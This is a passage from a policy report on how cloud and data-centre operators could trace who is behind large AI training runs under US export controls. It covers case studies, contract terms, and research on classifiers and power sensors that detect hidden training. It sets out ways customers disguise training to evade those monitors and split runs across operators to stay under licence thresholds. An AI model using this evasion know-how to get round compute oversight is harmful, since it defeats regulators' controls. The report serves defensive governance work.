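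No percentage test would connect Apex to Megaspeed, because neither is known to own shares in the other. BIS listed Apex because it judged there was a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in chip smuggling. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal avenue. Apex could pose a risk without having diverted any chips, so BIS's judgment and Alibaba's denial of diversion could both be true. Apex's payments to Megaspeed for computing are well documented, but they do not by themselves amount to smuggling. BIS's judgment is hard to assess because the agency hasn't made clear what it found.

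Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objects instead that BIS left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. This matters because a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS probably has the better argument for advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, some weaker foreign-made chips and networking parts may remain available.

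The listing alone doesn't stop anyone from renting chips that are already running. Malaysia's trade ministry has gone further, saying it would advise data centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies.

### ByteDance and Shenzhen University

Alibaba wasn't the only Chinese company using chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds, and was directly behind a lot of Malaysia's new data centre capacity. Patel cited no contracts, so his account of the scale is informed opinion. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that both ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas.

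If these accounts are right, an operator did not need to investigate ByteDance's ownership. A headquarters test would have immediately identified the company as Chinese, and the operator could still have served it under the rules as most people then read them.

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which it bought from an intermediary, Yunda Technology. Reuters found the purchase in a March 2024 tender document, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (2024). The university was one of at least 11 Chinese organisations whose tenders sought restricted American technology or cloud services. The four that named Amazon all went through Chinese intermediaries.

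The university didn't specify its project, so it may not have been a training run. At $5 per chip-hour, the money would have paid for eight chips for about a month. An order that small would, by itself, fall far below today's remote access threshold. Amazon could have identified every owner of Yunda without learning about the university, although Yunda had to name its supplier's service in a public tender.

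### Which remedies reach which cases

These cases fall into three kinds. In the first, a Chinese developer rents computing openly or through a subsidiary with a visible parent, as ByteDance and Apex did. In the second, an independent company supplies computing to a restricted customer, as Megaspeed did for Alibaba. In the third, someone conceals who owns or controls a company. A single deal can involve more than one kind. In Megaspeed's deal with Apex, for example, Apex's ownership was open, Megaspeed had no known Chinese parent at the time, and Megaspeed's public records understated Alice Huang's role.

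A separate case in Singapore's courts, about server purchases, may involve concealed control. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026), three of the defendants were officers of the companies they allegedly used. Investigators had to establish that the fourth controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. These are charges, not convictions, and they concern fraud in buying hardware rather than renting it.

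| Remedy | Open ownership | Independent provider | Concealed ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent rules | Only if listed parties own at least half | No, unless listed parties own half of the provider | Only once someone finds the hidden owner, who must also be listed |
| 25 percent form | Identifies large individual owners, but may miss a corporate parent | Identifies the provider's owners, not its users | Only if the company answers truthfully |
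| Headquarters test | Yes | Only when applied to the provider's customers | No, if the papers show a parent elsewhere |
| Remote access rule and end-user questions | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, if the provider discloses its users | May find the user without finding the owner |
| Entity List entry | Yes, for the companies it names | Yes, for the companies it names | Yes, until the owner forms another company |
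| Checks on funding, past owners and who gives orders | Seldom necessary | Can reveal who is paying for the chips | The most useful of these |

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and referred to "obviously pass-through shell companies". That description fits Swiftdata better than Megaspeed, which had data centres and real revenue. It also emphasises concealed ownership, but most of the computing described here reached Chinese companies through open contracts, which better shareholder records would have done little to address. The remote access rule now addresses these contracts directly by requiring overseas data centres that serve restricted companies to identify end users.

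The new duty may also make future cases harder to trace. Apex could register at Alibaba's building because few people thought the arrangement was illegal. A developer that now expects BIS to refuse a licence has a reason to replace a company like Apex with an unrelated one that has no visible parent in Hangzhou, and to pay it through a third party.

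## Tracing the developer from the training run itself

A developer can hide behind an unrelated company and pay through a third party, but its people still have to use the chips. Someone must specify the cluster, hold the accounts, load the code and data, monitor the run and collect the model. Banks and company registries have no record of most of this activity, but the compute operator already records much of it for billing, security and technical support.

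BIS's January 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers collect some of these records. Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024) lists the means and source of each customer's payments and the IP addresses from which people use or administer the account. An operator can still collect the same data where privacy law allows.

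### Who pays and who negotiates

Dunmore's bank sees a trading firm send money to a cloud company. The cloud operator also knows that the money paid for 4,000 chips for Alder, a company Dunmore doesn't appear to own. The payment record includes a name and a country that appear nowhere in Alder's ownership papers. This gives the operator good reason to request the agreement between the two companies and to ask whether anyone reimburses Dunmore.

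The explanation may be ordinary, since corporate groups often pay suppliers through one treasury company, and lenders sometimes pay a borrower's suppliers directly. Dunmore could be a financier that has never heard of Fenwick. Prepaid credits are harder to trace because the company that bought them may have resold them.

Emails and calendar invitations show who took part in the negotiations. A broker may negotiate the price without knowing what the chips are for, but someone who asks about memory per chip or the speed of the links between servers probably works for the team that will train the model. At Alder that person would come from Elm, so an operator that looked no further would mistake a contractor for the developer. If a Fenwick researcher joined one call to explain the specification, the invitation to that call may be the operator's only record of the laboratory.

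### Accounts and logins

An administrator account lets its holder create users, delete data and lock other people out. The operator should find out who can remove the other users, much as it asks who can dismiss a company's directors. Many customers connect their own sign-in system to the cloud, and the operator can then see which organisation vouches for each user. If Alder's users sign in through Elm's system, the operator has evidence linking Elm to Alder's training run.

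Administrators can also be outside IT contractors with no interest in the model. A developer that wants to stay hidden can ask for Alder email addresses for its staff. In a bare-metal rental, the customer rents whole servers, installs its own software and creates its own users, so the operator may see only the first account.

Login addresses show which network a person connected from and roughly where it is, but they are easy to disguise. An engineer in Shanghai who first connects to an office computer in Singapore will appear to be in Singapore, so logins from unrestricted countries prove very little. A login from a restricted country justifies a question, though the person may only be travelling. Comparing logins across customers can be more useful. If Alder and two apparently unrelated companies all administer their accounts from one office network, the operator can ask who works there.

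### Code, data and the finished model

Customers normally encrypt what they send, so the operator can see where files come from and how large they are, but not what they contain. A connection to a public code library doesn't help identify the developer, because many developers use the same libraries. Training data may come from a vendor that sells to anyone, so its source may not identify the developer either. Repeated downloads from a private server registered to Fenwick would be much stronger evidence of Fenwick's involvement.

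Some operators disclaim any role in what customers store. Under NVIDIA's cloud agreement, for example, the customer acknowledges that NVIDIA doesn't manage or control the content that users upload or share. Operators may still see some of that content in support requests, because engineers often paste in error messages and file paths, and a folder name such as "fenwick-final" could point to the developer. The operator should check its support terms before using this material for anything other than support.

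During training, engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint that can be used to restart the run also includes the training software's working numbers. At a typical 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, such a checkpoint for a model with 500 billion parameters takes up 6 to 8 terabytes, compared with about one terabyte for the finished model. Most checkpoints stay inside the data centre. If copies go to the same outside address every week, someone there probably wants to test the model or keep it safe.

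The address may identify only another cloud provider that rents storage to the recipient, and the copies may be ordinary backups. The final model may also never leave, since Fenwick could pay Alder to keep running it on the same chips. The operator would then learn more from seeing who sends queries to the model.

| Evidence | Managed cloud service | Bare-metal cloud | Data-centre landlord | Reseller |
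|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer and negotiators | Yes | Yes | For its own tenant | For its own buyer |
| Administrator accounts | Yes | Often only the first | No | Those it creates |
| Login addresses | Yes | Connections, but not always which user | No | If users log in through its website |
| Sources of code and data | Addresses and volumes | Addresses and volumes | Only if it also supplies the internet connection | Seldom |
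| Destinations of checkpoints and weights | Addresses and volumes | Addresses and volumes | Only if it also supplies the internet connection | Seldom |

### Matching a model released later

Months after Alder's run, a laboratory may release a model whose size and training dates match the operator's records. Several developers could have finished similar runs in the same period, so the match is only a lead. Researchers have better ways to test whether two models are related.

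*TokenPrint* (2026) describes a test that gives each model the same 250 factual prompts and compares the words closest to each model's internal state late in processing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.22 for two models with no documented relationship, 0.38 for models from the same developer, and 0.39 for different fine-tuned versions of one base model. Independently trained models that had learned from identical data scored highest, at 0.48. A high score might therefore mean that Fenwick trained both models, that a stranger fine-tuned a model Fenwick had published, or that two laboratories bought the same data.

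Other methods need less access to the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026) uses only a model's answers. It limits the model to a fixed set of choices and compares where its decisions change. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) argues that tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable, and offers a test that gives an exact probability of a false match. This test uses the order in which the original model was trained on its examples, which normally only its trainer knows.

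A compute operator seldom has the original model to compare with a released one. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the tester usually owns the original model and has full access to it, but the operator never had a copy of the model from Alder's run. The operator could ask Alder to deposit a cryptographic hash of the final weights (a short code calculated from the file). A matching hash would identify an unchanged release with near certainty, but even slight further training would change the hash. A sealed copy held by an independent custodian would allow a proper comparison, but it is unclear whether any developer would agree to that. In either case, the match would come too late to stop the run, though it may affect whether the operator renews the contract or reports a violation.

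### Recognising large training without reading data

Chip count and duration are the simplest signs of a large training run, and a cloud operator can get both from its invoices. Scher and Thiergart (2025) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that training a large model takes thousands of chips for many days. They think chip counts would work badly for checking a treaty, because whoever runs the whole data centre can break a large job into innocuous pieces. A cloud operator is in a better position because it assigns the chips itself, though a customer can still divide a run among several accounts or operators.

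Network traffic between servers can help the operator distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). In most large training runs, the servers exchange results after every step, so their traffic rises and falls together, while the cluster sends little to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, exchanges data with outside users all day. Traffic between chips in the same server is a poor guide, according to Scher and Thiergart, since both training and inference can split a model across chips.

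Power draw follows the same pattern, because chips use more power while they calculate than while they wait for results from other chips. If 4,000 chips work in sync for ten weeks with little outside traffic, the operator hardly needs a classifier to guess what they are doing. Classifiers matter for smaller jobs and for customers that disguise their work.

### Experiments with telemetry

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to a cloud operator's position. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When trained on eight of the chip models, it was at least 99 percent accurate on the ninth.

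The two researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. On a family it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 92.2 percent of the time on average. The hardest cases came from an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. In one, the evader's software ran a copy of that version and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30 percent. For disguises in this group that the classifier had not been trained on, the detection rate ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

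Training jobs were much harder to disguise when they ran on several chips. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised jobs that ran on up to eight chips at once, partly because the chips have to exchange data as they train. That is encouraging for runs of Alder's size, but the study included no tests on thousands of chips.

The false alarms need more attention than the headline accuracy. The classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. If such errors fell evenly across 30-second windows, a single inference service would trigger about 88 alarms a day:

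2,880 windows × 0.0306 ≈ 88

In practice, the classifier probably misclassifies a few customers constantly and most customers never. An operator should look at a pattern over days before it accuses anyone.

The classifier also depends on readings that the customer hasn't falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the server's operating system. A bare-metal customer often controls both and could report false readings, so the operator would need readings from equipment it controls itself, such as the rack's power supply.

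### Experiments with power sensors

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took readings ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which does not happen during inference.

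They then tried four disguises, each on all 17 models. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the other three caught at least 99 percent of samples. The fourth disguise mixed inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of those samples, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule for the brief dip in power during an update. LoRA adapts an existing model, so this disguise would be of little use to a developer training a large model from scratch.

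The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A ten-week job would take 14 to 33 weeks, and the customer would pay for every chip-hour.

Another approach starts from the work the customer says it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one H200 and built a detector that flags anything unlike it, without needing examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of training samples, including those disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training mixed into inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single event gives only a rough rate, but at that rate 4,000 chips with separate detectors would raise about 11,000 false alarms a day, so an operator would have to combine the readings.

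The weak point is the reference recording. Kimpson showed that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold could make the detector miss one hidden run completely. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught training that ran alone on the chip, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson was considering an inspector who distrusts the operator, but a customer could cheat in the same way while the operator recorded the customer's normal work. Tests with training hidden inside permitted work are therefore more useful than tests with ordinary training.

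A data-centre landlord usually can't attach probes to its tenants' chips, but it can meter a whole building's power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm of training steps in the power draw, about one step a second, even as that rhythm drifts. The software needs at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary billing meter provides. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

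Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the software. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the software detected at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing, which would raise Alder's bill from $34 million to between $66 million and $125 million.

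Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power readings, so its accuracy in a real data centre is unknown. The method detects a regular cycle, so other jobs with a similar cycle also trigger it.

Training may also become harder to tell from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction could become an unreliable basis for rules as developers use more computing power to run and adapt models. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model generates many answers and then trains on them. An operator that built its classifier on older training methods would have to keep testing it on newer ones.

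### Why recognising training does not identify the developer

Recognising a training run does not identify its developer. Alder's power trace would look the same whether the model belonged to Alder, Elm or Fenwick. With a perfect classifier, the operator would learn only that 4,000 chips had trained a model for ten weeks, which Alder may already have stated on its application form.

The classification is still useful for catching a false declaration. If Alder said it was rendering films, steady training would give the operator grounds to stop and ask who the model was for. The classification also shows when training ended, so the operator can check where large files went in the following days instead of searching ten weeks of traffic.

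### Contract terms that produce evidence

Power readings can't identify Fenwick, so the operator has to get the name from people and documents. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing, and advises operators to review how their contracts deal with later changes in use. The contract is the best place to require this information because the operator has more leverage before the customer signs.

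| Contract term | What the operator gets | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer names who directs the run and who receives the model | A signed answer to compare with payments, logins and file transfers | The real developer, if the customer lies |
| The customer discloses its own large customers | The companies behind a reseller or contract trainer | Users further down the chain |
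| The customer promptly reports any change of control | A reason to repeat the ownership checks | Control through a loan, unless the definition includes it |
| The operator may audit relevant records | The order for the model, invoices and proof of delivery | Papers that a subcontractor holds |
| The customer may not resell or share access without consent | A name before the new user arrives | Informal sharing of accounts |

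If the contract requires Alder to name "the developer", Alder could honestly name Elm, whose engineers do the work. It is better to ask separately who wrote the specification, who can stop the run, who will receive the weights and who will have the right to use them. Fenwick should appear in at least three of the four answers.

An audit right over Alder's files may not cover Elm's, and the agreement that names Fenwick could be in Elm's office. The contract should therefore require Alder to obtain the same right from its subcontractors. Alder may also have promised its clients confidentiality, and a new duty to disclose is of little use if complying would break that promise. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that data centre customers may have to amend their terms with their own customers as well as their contracts with the data centre.

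Some existing contract terms already give cloud operators grounds to act. Core42, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, prohibits uses subject to export controls unless the customer has first obtained every necessary government authorisation. GMI Cloud's *Reseller Agreement* lets the company cancel any order that fails its credit and compliance checks. But an operator can't learn who is training a model from either clause alone. It would have to ask about the reseller's customers as part of the check.

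At the end of the run, the operator should also ask for a statement of where the final weights went and who now holds them. It can check this against its own record of outgoing traffic. If Alder reports that it kept the model, but about a terabyte went to an unfamiliar address the day after training finished, the operator can ask about that transfer.

A false answer may expose Alder to legal action and give the operator the right to suspend service, but the answer won't protect an operator that ignored contrary evidence in its own logs.

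### Attestation and confidential computing

Hardware can prove some facts about a run without anyone having to trust the customer. In remote attestation, the manufacturer installs a secret key in the chip. When the system starts, the hardware hashes its firmware and, in some designs, the software it loads. It uses the key to sign these hashes together with a fresh random number from the checker, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The checker confirms the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

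A valid report is strong evidence that a genuine chip is running particular software. It provides information about the training code only if someone trustworthy has examined that code and recorded its hash. It doesn't show who wrote the code, who is paying or who will receive the model.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted memory, so that even the operator can't read the customer's code, data or weights while the job runs. Nvidia has offered it since the H100, which disables its performance counters in this mode because they could leak information. That also removes some of the evidence an operator could use to classify the customer's work. The operator can still record payments, chip-hours, power draw, and the addresses and volumes of network traffic. Operators normally promise not to read customers' data anyway, so they lose less than it might seem.

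The same technology could produce useful evidence if the customer cooperated. Alder could run software that has been examined, counts the operations in a run, and releases only the signed total. The software could also encrypt the final weights with a named recipient's key, and attestation would show the operator that nobody else could open the file. If Alder had named Fenwick, that would be good evidence that Fenwick received the model, but Alder could have named another company, which could then decrypt the file and pass it on. Proofs about a whole training run are also much less mature than proofs about the software on one server.

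*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler method for traffic, in which a device at the data centre's internet connection would hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves. An inspector could later ask for the records of a declared job and check that they matched the hashes. The scheme is meant for treaties between governments, but it would also suit a dispute with a customer. If Alder had to disclose what it sent to an unfamiliar address in March, the hashes would show whether it had altered the files since. The operator would still have to find out who was using that address.

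Rahman and Tajdari propose adding protected hardware to their classifier so that nobody could forge its readings, replay old ones or replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. Without such hardware, a contract can at least prohibit tampering. Core42's terms forbid customers from bypassing hardware security controls or firmware restrictions without the company's consent.

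### Objections from customers

A serious developer's most likely objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The size of a run, its starting date and the source of its data can reveal a laboratory's plans to competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, so a customer may be disclosing its plans to a rival. The operator can reply that it already knows how many chips the customer uses and can keep the developer's name within a small compliance team. The name and purpose of a secret project would still be new information to the operator.

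Supporters of monitoring often answer that the operator can collect only metadata, meaning records of how the service is used, not its contents. Heim and Egan argue that controls on cloud computing need not reduce privacy, because providers already collect usage data for billing. This data works well for measuring how much computing a customer uses, but finding the developer also requires logins, emails and individuals' names, which are considerably more intrusive.

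Physical measurements can also expose private information. Rahman and Tajdari say their once-a-second readings preserve privacy because they contain no code, data or weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured current ten million times a second, cite research that recovered the structure and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals. An operator classifying workloads should therefore take readings only as often as the task requires and delete them on a fixed schedule.

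Privacy law limits how an operator can use login records and administrators' names, which are often personal data under the EU's GDPR even when the customer is a company. An operator in Frankfurt can't rely on the GDPR's "legal obligation" ground to comply with an American export rule, because that ground covers only EU and member-state law. It would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which means weighing its need for each record against the individual's rights. Using these records is easier to justify for the ten people who administer a $34 million cluster than for every user of a large cloud.

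The commercial objection is that customers will go to providers that ask fewer questions. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that strict American controls could push customers towards less regulated countries, and recommended that the US coordinate with its partners. The November 2026 rule weakens this objection for large rentals abroad, since any foreign data centre that needs new American chips now has to answer its supplier's questions about its customers. The objection remains strong for data centres inside the United States, where the rule doesn't apply and a careful operator can lose business to a careless competitor.

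An independent auditor could satisfy some of the customers who object. The auditor would read the order for the model, the delivery records and the agreements with subcontractors, then tell the operator only who the developer was, where it was headquartered and whether the papers matched the operator's logs. The operator would not see the specification or the list of data suppliers. The operator should choose the auditor, even if the customer pays, because a firm that depends on Alder for its next job has little reason to look hard for Fenwick. A chip supplier or BIS might want more than a certificate, so the auditor should keep the papers and be free to produce them if the law requires it.

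## Checking the operator itself and runs divided among operators

The operator can appoint an auditor to check what Alder has said, but the operator may need checking too. It may belong to associates of the developer, or depend so heavily on one customer that it would rather not know who is behind that customer. Even if every operator is honest, the developer can rent a modest number of chips from each, so that no operator sees the whole run.

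### An operator with a reason not to look

Suppose Linden Cloud, a Malaysian operator, owns 5,000 H100s and bought most of them with money from its largest customer. Linden's staff could complete every check on that customer and still write down whatever the customer wanted. An operator may also be training a model for itself. Egan and Heim raised the possibility that large technology companies using their own chips should keep the same records as cloud providers, but someone outside the company would still have to inspect those records.

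The chip supplier's sales records are a good place to start. Suppliers that ship without a licence to American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia and four other countries must report to BIS each month. According to National Law Review, the reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type, number and TPP of the chips. They show how much hardware an operator has, but contain little information about customers it takes on after delivery.

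An inspector can check the customer list against the number of chips and their power use. Suppose Linden's list accounts for 1,800 chips and it calls the other 3,200 idle. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so Linden's 625 servers would draw about 6.4 megawatts at full load. If 400 of them were idle and each drew a quarter of its full load, the total would be about 3.3 megawatts. A meter reading near 6 megawatts would mean that someone missing from the list was probably using the supposedly idle chips, or that Linden was using them itself. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their chip imports and their power use, which would make this comparison possible.

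Suppliers can also set conditions on whom an operator serves. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. If "business" is measured in chips, Linden could still rent 2,450 H100s to Chinese customers. Those chips total about 39 million TPP, more than three times the threshold in the remote access rule. Nvidia would also have to rely on Linden to report which customers were Chinese.

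Governments attach conditions of their own. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, applicants for certain licences to export chips to China must list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, but the test confirms the chips' capabilities and does not cover their users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the government imposes similar customer checks case by case, and attaches "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to licences for some Middle Eastern countries.

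### Inspection, audit and penalties

An inspector who only counts chips learns little about customers. The BIS official who saw unopened boxes at Megaspeed had reason to worry about the equipment, but could not tell from the boxes who was renting the rest of it. To find out, an inspector should pick servers at random, ask which account used each one on a particular day, and trace that account to a contract, an invoice and a payment. An inspector who started from the customer files would miss any customer that Linden had left out.

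A fairly small sample is enough to find a large omission. If a tenth of the servers are working for someone Linden has concealed, the chance that 40 randomly chosen servers include none of them is:

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%

Linden could still produce a forged contract for each server. An auditor can make this harder by writing directly to the customers and their banks, using contact details that don't come from Linden. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

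Linden shouldn't choose its own auditor, for the same reason that Alder shouldn't. A regulator or the chip supplier could choose one and bill Linden. The supplier is the weaker choice because it earns money from each sale, so it may prefer an auditor who finds nothing wrong.

| Outside check | What it verifies about customers | How a dishonest operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales records | The users named at the time of sale | Take on other users after delivery |
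| Chip imports compared with power use | That someone is using chips the operator calls idle | Attribute the use to a front company |
| Inspection of randomly chosen servers | Which account used each server | Forge the account records and contracts |
| Audit with direct confirmation | That the customer and its bank confirm the contract and payments | Use a front company that confirms everything |

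None of these checks would identify Fenwick if Alder were willing to lie for it. But they can establish that Linden's customer list is complete, and the auditor can then repeat the ownership and end-user checks on the largest customers.

Violating American export controls can bring a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison if the violation is wilful. But the United States may struggle to collect from a company with no American assets, and a company formed for a single run has little to fear from losing access to new chips. Penalties therefore have to reach such a company's directors, owners and financiers. Its engineers may also be the only people who know who gives the orders, which is a good reason to pay informants. FinCEN's programme already offers them 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in successful sanctions cases with penalties above $1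 million.

### Six hundred chips from each of four operators

Now suppose Fenwick has its headquarters in Shanghai and arranges for four unconnected foreign operators to provide 600 H100s each:

600 × 15,824 TPP ≈ 9.5 million TPP per operator

4 × 9.5 million ≈ 38 million TPP in total

Each operator is below the 12 million threshold, while Fenwick's total is more than three times that. If each operator has over 1,200 H100s, Fenwick also uses less than half of any one operator's capacity and so avoids the older control on primary users. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, the 2,400 chips perform about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations. In about seven weeks, they could match the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

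The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", but lawyers paraphrase the definition differently. Morrison Foerster describes facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole, while Katten uses "or" instead of "and". Fenwick's software would divide the training among the four sites and keep a copy of the model at each, so the sites are arguably linked under Katten's version. Under Morrison Foerster's, they would also have to share resources.

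A more serious obstacle is that the definition concerns how data centres operate, and only Fenwick's job connects these four. Holland & Knight describes linked sites as operating as "a single pooled resource", which doesn't fit four businesses unaware of one another very well. The definition therefore probably doesn't cover Fenwick's arrangement. WhiteFibre offers a clear example of linked sites. It joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over dedicated fibre and sells them as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). If those sites were abroad, they would count as linked under either version.

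Even if the definition covered the four sites, an operator that didn't know about the other three might lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. The export regulations separately prohibit transactions intended to evade them. Fenwick might violate that provision by deliberately splitting the run, though its lawyers would argue that it had evaded no licence requirement if no operator needed a licence.

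WilmerHale notes that the rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular shipments or users. BIS could close this gap by writing to the four operators, without changing the definition, but it would first have to find out about the run.

### How well distant sites can train one model

The gap matters only if four distant sites can train a model about as well as one large site. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter. If the sites exchanged updates after every training step, as is usual, each would have to send and receive 200 gigabytes about every ten seconds, which requires a connection of roughly 160 gigabits per second each way.

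Large companies are building networks for this purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes "scale-across" links from Google, Cisco and Marvell that join clusters in different buildings or regions, though distance still adds delay and links can become congested. Fenwick would have trouble ordering such links without the operators noticing.

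A training run split between Frankfurt and Singapore probably doesn't need especially fast links between the sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, the sites average the changes, and all of them continue from the result. If the sites exchange updates only every 100 steps, the connection needs 1.6 gigabits per second, well within what a commercial data centre can supply. Compressing the updates reduces that further. The delay between Frankfurt and Singapore is well under a second, which hardly matters when the sites exchange updates only about every 17 minutes.

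| Published result | Size of model | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | Training on up to 112 H100s across three continents |
| Charles and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025) | Up to 10 billion | The quality lost by using several copies shrank as models grew |
| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on scattered machines, starting from an existing model |
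| *Covenant-72B* (2026) | 72 billion | Training from scratch over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens |

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so *Covenant-72B* used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Fenwick's run would be about 15 times larger. The published runs don't prove that the method works as well at that size, particularly for model designs the researchers didn't test. But the Covenant developers had to coordinate participants who could join and leave, whereas Fenwick would have four professionally run sites. It would be unwise to assume that the distance between sites will prevent a run of this size.

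Splitting is much less practical for the largest runs. A developer that rented the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would have to use at least 43 unconnected operators to stay under the threshold at each. It would have to negotiate 43 contracts and keep 43 sites running together, and each site would add a chance of discovery. The loophole is therefore most useful to a developer training a good model somewhat below the frontier.

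The method also leaves evidence at each site. With an exchange every 100 steps, the operator would see about 86 outgoing transfers a day of 200 gigabytes each, or roughly 17 terabytes in total. Backups can be regular too, but they seldom bring back the same amount of data each time. An operator that sees this pattern should ask whether the job shares model updates with chips elsewhere, and it can include the same question in the contract. The customer may lie, and the operator still can't tell how many other sites there are without information from the other operators.

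### How banks share suspicions

Banks face the same problem when a customer divides its money among several of them. American law addresses it through reports to the government and information sharing between banks.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve crime or an attempt to avoid the reporting rules. It normally has 30 days from detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. FinCEN can then compare reports from banks that don't know of each other's involvement.

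Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law, lets financial institutions voluntarily share information with each other. An institution must first notify FinCEN, renew the notice each year, and check that the other institution has done the same. If it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, it can then exchange names, account details and the reasons for its concern. Both institutions must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to keep an account. If they follow these rules, the law protects them from civil liability for sharing.

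A bank can't use 314(b) to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it can share the underlying facts, and two banks may file a joint report. If four banks supplied accounts as Fenwick does and shared such facts, they might discover that Dunmore was paying for all four customers.

Singapore has a more structured system. Since April 2024, six large banks have used COSMIC, a platform owned by the country's central bank. A bank may request information about a customer once it sees certain warning signs, and must place an alert on the platform when the signs are serious enough. COSMIC covers only a few risks, including the misuse of companies and the financing of weapons proliferation.

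### What compute operators would need

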